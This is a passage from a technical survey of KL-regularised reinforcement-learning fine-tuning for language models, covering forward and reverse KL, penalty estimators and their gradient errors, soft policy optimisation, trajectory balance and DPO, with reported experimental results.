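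At $\beta = 0.1$, the target probabilities are about 0.0001, 0.667 and 0.333. Consider two poor approximations to it: a narrow policy that gives B 0.998 and the other two 0.001 each, and the untrained reference. The reverse divergence is 0.40 for the narrow policy and 5.8 for the reference, because the reference puts 70% of its probability where the target has almost none. The forward divergence is 1.67 for the narrow policy, because it has almost lost C, and 1.20 for the reference. The reference is therefore a better fit by the forward measure, even though it is wrong 70% of the time and the narrow policy almost always gives the same correct answer. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking and forward KL is called mass-covering.

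Khalifa and colleagues fit the policy to their target by minimising the forward measure. This means maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta$ under the target, as in ordinary supervised training, but they have no samples from the target to train on, so they use importance weights. The algorithm draws responses from a proposal model $q$, initially the pretrained model, and multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by $P(y)/q(y)$, where $P$ is the target before division by $Z$. The policy replaces $q$ whenever it approximates the target better than $q$ does, because a better proposal makes the weights vary less.

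When the policy itself serves as the proposal, the weight is $P(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, and the update looks like REINFORCE with that weight as the reward. However, it doesn't maximise expected reward, because the average of $P/\pi_\theta$ under $\pi_\theta$ is the same constant, $Z$, for any policy that covers the target. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues noticed that this constant makes a natural baseline. Subtracting it reduced the noise in the gradient, and in their experiments the models met their constraints better and trained more stably on small batches. This is some evidence for keeping the reinforcement-learning view, since the improvement came directly from it.

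The narrow policy above, which produces C once in a thousand samples, also shows how the two updates differ in practice. When it samples C, the forward update has a weight of about 332 (the ratio of target to policy, minus 1), while the reverse update has a weight of about 6, because it depends on the logarithm of that ratio. On average, the forward update raises the probability of C more than 50 times as strongly. But it does so in rare, very large steps, which quickly become unmanageable for long responses with sequence-level ratios.

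A simpler forward method samples only from the reference. Fan shows that supervised training on these samples, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, minimises the forward divergence from the tilted target. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a small $\beta$, this amounts to training only on the correct answers. The weights cannot explode as the policy changes, but the method learns nothing about answers that the reference almost never gives.

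The direction of the fit is a separate choice from the direction of the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that replacing the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ changes the optimum to $\beta\,\pi_0(y)/(\kappa - r(y))$, with $\kappa$ chosen to make the distribution sum to 1. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, this optimum gives the wrong answer a probability of 6.8%, compared with 0.01% for the tilted target. GX-Chen and colleagues add that the gradient of this objective is not a forward-KL gradient, so swapping the penalty does not make training mass-covering.

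Kruszewski and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of the two fitting criteria. They kept one target, the reference conditioned on success, and varied only the divergence, using a family with a setting $\alpha$ that runs from forward KL near 0 to reverse KL near 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and tested it on 200 others. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method they tried. At 0.995 and above, it matched standard reinforcement learning on the first attempt and usually solved more problems within 256 attempts, though fewer than at $\alpha = 0.25$. They conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this.

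The result covers one model and one task, and training with low values of $\alpha$ was unstable until the researchers capped the weights. The result also doesn't establish the cause. The network may be unable to represent the target, so that each divergence has a different best approximation, or the divergences may share an optimum but lead to different training paths towards it. Kruszewski and colleagues propose testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during training. If the final model still shows the early emphasis on coverage, the training path affects the outcome.

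## How is the penalty for a whole response computed, and how do common shortcuts change it?

The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is an average over every response the policy could generate. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are more than $10^{517}$ strings of just 100 tokens, so training software can't compute this average exactly and instead estimates it from a few sampled responses. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value, and in several popular implementations the gradient of the estimate is wrong on average even though the estimate itself is right on average.

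### Three estimators

For a response sampled from the policy, let $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$, which is the sum of the log-ratios $\ell_t$ of its tokens. John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning researcher, compared three estimators in a 2020 blog post, and his labels for them have stuck:

$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, so $k_1$ is unbiased. But it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the sampled response is less likely under the policy than under the reference, even though the divergence itself is never negative. $k_2$ is never negative and usually varies less, but its average is close to the divergence only when the two models are close. $k_3$ adds $e^{-\ell} - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero under the policy because $e^{-\ell} = \pi_0/\pi_\theta$ averages 1,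 as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can. $k_3$ is therefore also unbiased, and it is never negative.

Take the earlier two-outcome example, with a policy of (0.9, 0.1), a reference of (0.5, 0.5) and a true divergence of 0.368.

| Estimator | First outcome | Second outcome | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
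| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

Here $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$. Its reputation for low variance comes from policies that have barely moved from the reference. For example, if the policy is (0.6, 0.4), the standard deviation is 0.199 for $k_1$ and 0.005 for $k_3$.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested these estimators on a model that had moved further from the original. They tuned a GPT-2 model towards positive film reviews and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The average divergence from the original model was 6.76. Estimates from one response per prompt had a standard deviation of 0.16 with $k_1$ and 2.54 with $k_3$, and the $k_3$ estimates averaged only 6.28, which they attributed to numerical instability. The problem comes from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often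 and the tuned model hardly ever writes, so $e^{-\ell}$ is enormous when one appears.

They applied $k_3$ to the whole response. Most training software applies it to each token and adds up the results, which is also unbiased and gives much less extreme values. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the reference, the exponential for the whole response is about 17,000, while the exponential for each token is 1.05. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that do not write from left to right and so do not provide token-by-token probabilities. It rejects $k_3$ because of this exponential and uses $k_2$ instead, after an experiment on Sudoku puzzles in which the choice of estimator proved crucial for stable learning.

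Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator than any of the three. At each position of a sampled response, they compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which requires a sum over the vocabulary rather than over all responses. This reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. It adds little computation because the models compute those distributions anyway. They then tuned 18 models with this estimator and 18 with $k_1$, over a range of $\beta$. Their estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence.

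### The term that per-token penalties lose

The policy enters the divergence twice, as the distribution that the responses come from and inside $\ell$. As the previous section noted, the second adds nothing to the average gradient. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\,\ell\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,]$$

Now write both factors as sums over tokens. This gives a term for every pair of positions: the log-ratio at position $s$ times the gradient for the token at position $t$. Pairs with $s < t$ average zero, because a token cannot affect what came before it. The rest fall into two groups:

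$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{s>t} \ell_s\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The first expectation covers each token's own divergence. The second covers the token's effect on later tokens, since it steers the response towards text where the policy and the reference agree or disagree. A common implementation estimates a divergence at each position, adds these up and differentiates the total. The value is right, but the gradient contains at best the first expectation. Tang and Munos (2025) describe this split in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and name TRL and Open Instruct among the open-source projects that may be affected.

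A two-token example shows which part of the gradient a per-token penalty omits. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the policy and the reference model each give both options a probability of 0.5. After A, their next-token distributions are identical. After B, the policy's is (0.9, 0.1) and the reference's is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence over whole responses is then $0.5 \times 0.368 = 0.184$. Choosing B less often would lower it, and the gradient for B's logit (the raw score that the network turns into a probability) is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.368 = 0.092$. A per-token penalty gives a gradient of zero at the first position because the two models already match there, so it corrects only the second token.

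Exact per-token divergences alone do not solve this. Amini and colleagues' gradient formula includes an extra term for the probability of the text so far, and this term plays the same role as the second expectation above.

### In the reward or in the loss

An implementation can use an estimate $k$ in two ways. It can subtract $\beta k$ from the reward as a constant, as PPO usually does, and compute the gradient with REINFORCE. Or it can add $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiate through it. GRPO, a token-level method described in a later section, made the second way common with $k_3$. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), $k_3$ was appealing because it has low variance and is never negative.

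The full gradient of the estimator's average has one part for each placement:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{in the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}_{\text{in the reward}}$$

Automatic differentiation takes the sampled responses as given, so a penalty in the loss supplies only the first part. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second. In the two-outcome example, raising the first logit changes the first outcome's log-probability at a rate of 0.1 and the second's at a rate of −0.9. The true gradient is therefore $0.9 \times 0.588 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-1.609) \times (-0.9) = 0.198$. It is positive, so a step against it lowers the first logit and moves the policy back towards an even split. The same arithmetic for each estimator and placement gives:

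| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| $k_2$ | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

Differentiating $k_1$ gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which does not depend on the reference model. This gradient averages to zero, so putting $k_1$ in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. The penalty has the correct gradient on average when $k_1$ is placed in the reward instead.

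Of the three estimators, only $k_2$ is biased, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient expression, $\ell\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are interchangeable on fresh samples. Their proof treats the whole response as one action. Token-level code instead squares each token's log-ratio separately, so its gradient includes each token's effect on its own penalty but omits its effect on the penalties of later tokens.

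Differentiating $k_3$ in the loss gives $(1 - e^{-\ell})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, whose average is the gradient of the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. As the previous section showed, that penalty has a different optimum from the tilted target, with far more probability on wrong answers at a small $\beta$. Tang and Munos checked this on a problem with 100 possible outcomes, and the policy converged to the other optimum. They call the restraining effect incidental. All of it comes from the term $e^{-\ell} - 1$, which was added only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimator unbiased but scales its average gradient in the loss by the same constant.

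Liu and colleagues compare the gradient coefficient that $k_3$ gives when used in the loss with the correct one. If a response is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct coefficient is 4.6, but $k_3$ gives 0.99. If it is 100 times less likely, the correct coefficient is −4.6, but $k_3$ gives −99. The $k_3$ gradient is therefore too small on the responses that training has boosted most and far too large on rare ones.

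The mismatch is greater for long responses. Token-level $k_3$ uses the opposite divergence at each position, but on text sampled from the policy, while computing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ over whole responses would need text sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos note that the result is not even a partial gradient of any known divergence between whole responses.

Putting $k_3$ in the reward gives the worst result. Its gradient is the true KL gradient minus the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $0.198 - 0.400 = -0.202$. The sign is wrong, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. With the policy at (0.6, 0.4), the gradient is only −0.003. This outward push is therefore negligible at first but grows as the policy drifts, which speeds up the drift.

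Where the penalty is applied also matters when software divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, as GRPO does. Rescaling the rewards but not the penalty changes the effective $\beta$. If half the answers to a prompt are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the effective $\beta$ is half the nominal one. Liu and colleagues recommend subtracting the penalty before rescaling, which preserves the trade-off that $\beta$ was meant to set.

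### What the errors do in training

Tang and Munos ran two tests on Llama models. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and it stayed close to its reference. Using $k_1$ in the loss gained the least reward for a given divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss and the correct gradient gained similar amounts, probably because the two directions of KL nearly coincide when the distributions are close. In the second test, there was no reward, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference that it started far away from. Using $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. The correct per-token gradient reduced the divergence, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, particularly after they cut its noise by subtracting a leave-one-out baseline or by dropping the pairs of positions that average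 zero.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report the broadest comparison on reasoning tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 problems, using fresh samples, five responses per prompt and a leave-one-out baseline. They tried $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was more stable but became unstable at $\beta = 1$. The instability was probably caused by gradient noise, which grows with $\beta$. Where training stayed stable, the results resembled those with no penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$.

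The other two configurations, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, were stable throughout, and both did better with a smaller $\beta$. The researchers tested the resulting models on two further sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, did better than $k_3$ in the loss in every comparison. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so these results do not show that the correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

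Another run gives stronger evidence because it corrects the gradient while still using $k_3$. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the gradient. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, this beat $k_3$ in the loss alone on every evaluation and was the best of all the configurations outside mathematics. In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to predict the inputs or outputs of code snippets. $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward again hurt performance, but the run with no penalty did best. A later section discusses whether to use a penalty at all.

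Liu and colleagues obtained a less flattering result for the correct gradient. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models at $\beta = 0.5$. $k_2$ in the loss kept the models closer to the reference than $k_3$ did, with steadier rewards, but did not score higher:

| Average score on mathematics benchmarks | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 16.0 |
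| No penalty | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 41.8 | 30.9 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 31.4 | 24.1 |

Both teams compared configurations at equal $\beta$, but the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy more in one configuration than in another. In both sets of experiments, less restraint meant higher scores, so some of the gap between $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss could come from a difference in restraint. Tang and Munos compared methods at equal divergence instead, and found no gap near the reference. The case against using $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward is solid, since algebra and experiment agree. Switching from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward has good support in theory, but strong support in practice only when the policy moves far from the reference.

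Training frameworks have not settled on one way to apply the penalty. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Open Instruct applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 directly in the loss. Liu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF has adopted $k_2$ in the loss.

### When the samples are stale

All of these gradients are for responses sampled from the current policy. Suppose the responses instead come from a behaviour policy $\mu$ of (0.8, 0.2), with the current policy at (0.9, 0.1) and the reference at (0.5, 0.5) as before. Without a correction for this mismatch, using $k_2$ in the loss gives a gradient of 0.337 rather than 0.198, and using $k_3$ gives 0.756 rather than 0.400.

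The average gradient of $k_1$ in the loss is now −0.1 instead of zero, because $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = -\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Descending this loss increases the policy's distance from the behaviour policy, so trying to enforce the first soft constraint works against the second. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' observation that the instabilities of $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward became more pronounced when they made several updates per batch.

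The standard remedy is an importance weight. A penalty in the reward gets whatever weight the algorithm applies to the reward, but a penalty in the loss needs its own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO omits this weight, and they correct this by multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio of the current to the old probability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, adopts the same correction and notes that the original $k_3$ is least reliable for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference.

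This correction accounts for staleness and, if the software also differentiates through the ratio, restores the part of the gradient that was lost by placing the penalty in the loss. On fresh samples the ratio equals 1, but its derivative is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which supplies the missing part. In the two-outcome example, the result is $0.400 - 0.202 = 0.198$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$, which is correct for a single token on fresh samples but still biased on stale ones.

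A ratio for one token corrects only that token's own divergence. Correcting the effect on later tokens requires the product of the ratios up to each position, which *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* identifies as the unbiased correction for GRPO's reward term. For a long response, that product is as unstable as the sequence weight $W$. Shah and colleagues therefore regard all their configurations as biased off-policy and tested them empirically. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number game, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the generating copy may lag behind). Training remained stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but not with the other two configurations or with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at level 10, where $k_1$ in the reward again outscored $k_3$ in the loss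 on every evaluation.

Putting the penalty in the reward and choosing the right baseline keeps the right optimum without any weights. At the tilted target, the penalised reward $r - \beta\ell$ equals $\beta \log Z$ for every response. If the baseline equals that value, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change, whichever model generated the samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that, within a broad family of methods, only this combination or weights for whole responses leave the optimal policy in place. A group mean of penalised rewards works as the baseline because all the penalised rewards in a group are equal at the target. A group mean of plain rewards, with the penalty in a separate loss term, generally does not preserve the optimum. So $k_1$ in the reward and $k_2$ in the loss are equivalent on fresh samples but can differ on stale ones.

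### Entropy per token and entropy per response

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so the same split applies. The entropy of the whole response is the expected sum of the next-token entropies along the way. Its gradient has one part for each token's own entropy and one for the token's effect on the entropy of what follows. The usual per-token bonus computes the entropy of each next-token distribution exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and differentiates it. The first part is then correct and the second is missing. (Code that differentiates only $-\log \pi_\theta$ of the sampled token gets neither, for the same reason that $k_1$ in the loss fails.)

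Suppose that only one continuation is possible after a first token A, while two equally likely ones are possible after B. At the first token, a per-token entropy bonus is highest when A and B each have a probability of 0.5. The entropy over whole responses is then 1.04. Its maximum is 1.10, reached when all three responses are equally likely, which requires choosing B two-thirds of the time. At the even split, the gradient of the whole-response entropy with respect to B's logit is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times \log 2 = 0.17$, while the per-token gradient is zero.

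Per-token shortcuts ignore how each token affects the penalty or bonus on later tokens. This is a drawback for a KL penalty, because the reference model helps indicate which continuations are sensible. It may be an advantage for an entropy bonus. A whole-response bonus rewards the policy for choosing openings that leave more options, including those that lead to longer or more rambling text, and a per-token bonus does not.

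## Can the model be fitted to the target directly, without a policy gradient?

The tilted target satisfies an equation that holds for every response separately. Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

For a given prompt, $\beta \log Z$ is a single number. Only one policy satisfies the equation for all responses, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Training can therefore measure how far each sampled response is from satisfying it and reduce the error by regression. With $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ as before, the error and the loss are

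$$\delta(y) = r(x,y) - \beta\ell - \beta \log Z(x), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta(y)^2\big]$$

In the running example, where A is wrong, B and C are right, and $\beta = 0.5$, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.535. Before training, $\ell$ is zero for every response, so the error is −0.535 for A and +0.465 for B and C. When the model matches the target, all three errors are zero.

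The behaviour policy $\mu$ determines only how much each error counts. As long as it can produce every response, the loss is zero only at the target. The samples can therefore come from an old copy of the policy, a different model or a person, without importance weights. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, call this property generation consistency. They contrast it with the ordinary policy gradient for the penalised objective, which misses the optimum when naively applied to off-policy samples.

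### Soft values for unfinished responses

In the Meta paper *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a training method (SPO) on this equation. They use a reward of 0 for a correct program and −1 for a failed one, and they extend the equation from whole responses to single tokens.

Their starting point is the soft value of an unfinished response, which measures how well the reference policy would do if it took over from there:

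$$Q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\leq t}\big]$$

The soft value is $Q_0 = \beta \log Z$ before the first token and equals the reward after the last. If the reference policy would finish correctly with probability $S_t$, the average inside the logarithm is $S_t + (1 - S_t)\,e^{-1/\beta}$. The experiments use $\beta = 1/\log 100{,}000$, about 0.087, which gives a failure a weight of 0.00001. As long as $S_t$ is well above 0.00001, the soft value is about $\tfrac{1}{5}\log_{10} S_t$.

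Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, so that $Q_0 = -0.4$. If a token commits the program to a good algorithm and raises the chance of success to 10%, the soft value rises to −0.2. The token's advantage is the change in soft value, $A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$, here +0.2. The target gives each token the probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{A_t/\beta}$$

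so it chooses this token ten times as often as the reference policy does. That is Bayes' rule applied to one token. If the program turns out to be correct, the advantages add up to 0.4, and the whole response is 100 times as likely under the target as under the reference.

The advantages over any stretch of tokens add up to the difference between the soft values at its ends, a property called path consistency. Earlier methods had to train their models to satisfy it. *Trust-PCL* (2017), designed for continuous control, trained a policy and a separate value network to reduce the squared inconsistency on many stretches of each episode drawn from a buffer.

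SPO needs no value network. It reads the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards and uses the policy itself to define the advantages and soft values:

$$A_t^\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad Q_t^\theta = \hat{Q}_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} A_s^\theta$$

Here $\hat{Q}_0$ is an estimate of the prompt's soft value. Cohen and colleagues call this the cumulative parameterisation. Path consistency now holds automatically, because $Q_t^\theta$ is a running total of the advantages. The soft values must also satisfy a Bellman equation, which links the value at one step to the values of all possible next tokens. That holds too, whatever the network's weights:

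$$\beta \log \sum_{y_{t+1}} \pi_0\, e^{(Q_t^\theta + A_{t+1}^\theta)/\beta} = Q_t^\theta + \beta \log \sum_{y_{t+1}} \pi_0\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_0} = Q_t^\theta + \beta \log 1 = Q_t^\theta$$

All that is left is to train $Q_T^\theta$ to equal the actual reward at the end of the response. If it does so for every response, working backwards through the Bellman equation shows that every earlier soft value is also correct. The difference $r - Q_T^\theta$ is the error $\delta$ with $\hat{Q}_0$ in place of $\beta \log Z$.

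To get $\hat{Q}_0$, Cohen and colleagues draw 800 responses per prompt from the reference policy before training and put the fraction that succeed into the formula for $Q_0$. This works for moderately hard problems. But if the reference policy solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, all 800 samples fail about two-thirds of the time, and the estimate is then −1 rather than −0.66. With the correct value, the loss is zero when failed programs are about 50 times less likely than under the reference policy, but with −1 it pushes them back towards their original probability.

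### The experiment on programming contests

Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, for 100,000 steps with 128 responses per step. They compared SPO with a well-tuned PPO that used the same $\beta$. They averaged the results over test problems from CodeContests and TACO, a similar collection. Pass@10 is the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes all the tests, and pass@1 is the same measure for a single attempt.

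One SPO run used only responses from recent copies of the policy. These were generated at randomly chosen temperatures, so even they were not true samples from the policy. In the other run, half the data was a fixed set of correct solutions from the reference policy, earlier SPO and PPO runs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and human programmers.

SPO's pass@10 rose steadily during training, while PPO's fell slightly. The half-offline SPO run had the highest pass@10. PPO did best on pass@1, with 8.4%, compared with 6.3% for half-offline SPO and 6.0% for online SPO. Cohen and colleagues explain that PPO soon learns to produce a single solution per problem, so further attempts add little. SPO was 85% faster because it sent new weights to the machines generating responses only once every ten batches, whereas PPO sent them after every batch.

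The half-offline run had access to solutions that PPO did not, so the online run is the fairer comparison, and it also beat PPO on pass@10. Both methods had the same reference policy and $\beta$, and therefore the same target, so the target cannot explain the difference in diversity. For a training problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, the target solves it 99% of the time. Scores below 10% on unseen problems are therefore weak evidence of how close either policy came to the target.

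Shorter runs compared versions of the loss:

- The main runs used a cross-entropy loss, which treats $e^{Q_T^\theta/\beta}$ as a predicted probability of success. The plain squared loss improved faster.
- Adding a target at every token, inferred from the final reward and the policy's own later advantages, made no substantial difference with the squared loss and did serious harm with cross-entropy.
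- Adding measured soft values at a few important tokens helped significantly. A search procedure repeatedly split responses in half to find the tokens where the chance of success changed most, and estimated that chance from ten completions at each token it visited. Training on those completions without the measured values gave no gain.

The last two results suggest that SPO's own intermediate values contain little information beyond the final reward, as we might expect when they are consistent by construction. Measured values contain more, but each one requires extra generation.

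### Trajectory balance

A second line of work reached the same loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets). These networks build an object step by step, such as a molecule, and aim to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a positive score $R$. The name comes from picturing a total flow $Z$ that enters at the start and divides at every step according to the policy. The amount that reaches each finished object should equal its score. Trajectory balance is this requirement for one complete path. A language model can write a given text in only one order, so the requirement is

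$$Z(x)\,\pi_\theta(y|x) = R(x,y)$$

With $R = \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the equation at the start of this section. (Diffusion language models, which turn noise into text, can reach the same text by several paths. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) extends trajectory balance to them.)

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves that the GFlowNet loss for partial paths is proportional to the path consistency loss. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the GFlowNet loss with a reference policy, multiplied by $\beta^2$, equals the Trust-PCL loss.

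They also re-examined a published comparison in which the reference policy produced points in 25 equally likely clusters and the target gave the clusters unequal weights. Trajectory balance had recovered this target, but KL-penalised REINFORCE had not. The earlier researchers had given REINFORCE the GFlowNet reward, which is the exponential of what reinforcement learning calls the reward, so REINFORCE was optimised for the wrong target. With the right reward and the same exploratory samples as trajectory balance, it recovered the target equally well.

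The gradient shows how closely the two methods are related. For one response,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\delta(y)^2 = -\beta\,\big(r - \beta\ell - \beta\log Z\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

This is the REINFORCE update with the penalty in the reward and $\beta \log Z$ as the baseline. If the responses are sampled from the current policy and held fixed during differentiation, the average gradient of the loss is exactly $-\beta\,\nabla_\theta J_\beta$, so fitting the target directly is a policy gradient method that increases the penalised reward. An error in $Z$ does not bias the update, because the contribution of any constant baseline averages to zero.

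### Estimating the normaliser

The value of $Z$ does matter on stale samples. If all samples in the running example come from the reference policy and we wrongly set $\log Z$ to 0 instead of 1.07, no policy can make every error zero, and the best compromise depends on how often each response is sampled. The loss is then lowest when the wrong answer A has a probability of 0.44, compared with 0.24 under the target.

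A simple remedy is to sample $K$ responses to the same prompt and replace $\beta \log Z$ with the mean of their penalised rewards:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(r_i - \beta\ell_i\big)$$

The loss is then proportional to the variance of the penalised rewards within the group. The variance is zero only if these rewards are all equal, which again holds only at the target, so in the example the probability of A returns to 0.24. With independent samples, the expected loss is $(K-1)/K$ times the true variance, so a small group adds noise but does not change the optimum. The update uses the group mean of penalised rewards as its baseline, which is safe on stale samples, as the previous section showed. *GFlowPO* (2026), which trains a model to write prompts, also uses a group estimate because learning $\log Z$ with a network proved unstable.

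With two responses, the variance depends only on the difference between their penalised rewards, and $Z$ cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this cancellation when people have compared responses but not scored them. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in their rewards. Replacing each reward with $\beta\ell + \beta \log Z$ leaves $\beta(\ell - \ell')$, and DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. With $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio that is 10 higher counts as a reward that is 1 higher. DPO needs neither a reward model nor new samples. In the ideal case it has the same optimum as the penalised objective, but its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios in each pair, so the probabilities of both responses can fall by the same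 factor without changing the loss.

### Training from a buffer of old responses

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses the group estimate in a system called TBA, designed to keep all the hardware busy. Several "searcher" machines continuously generate responses with slightly old copies of the policy, while one "trainer" updates the policy from a shared buffer. Every few steps, the searchers send their new responses to the buffer and receive the trainer's new weights. For each prompt, the trainer samples either from the newest responses or from the whole buffer, where it can favour responses with high rewards. It uses 20 responses per prompt to reduce the noise in the gradient.

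On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, training with TBA improved a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to an average of 54.6% over three runs. Each run took 82 minutes on four GPUs. VinePPO, the only earlier method with similar accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long. An asynchronous version of DPO designed for speed took 1.5 times as long and was 1.8 points less accurate. On summarising Reddit posts, a 410-million-parameter model trained with TBA won 86% of comparisons with reference summaries, according to a larger reward model. PPO had the same win rate. TBA was about five times as fast as asynchronous DPO on this task.

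The results for red-teaming, where one model searches for prompts that elicit harmful replies from another, are harder to interpret because TBA was about seven times as fast as ordinary trajectory balance but used four to eight times as many GPUs. For the Llama models, TBA used 46 GPU-hours, compared with 37 for the ordinary version. With GPT-2, its attacks were also less varied.

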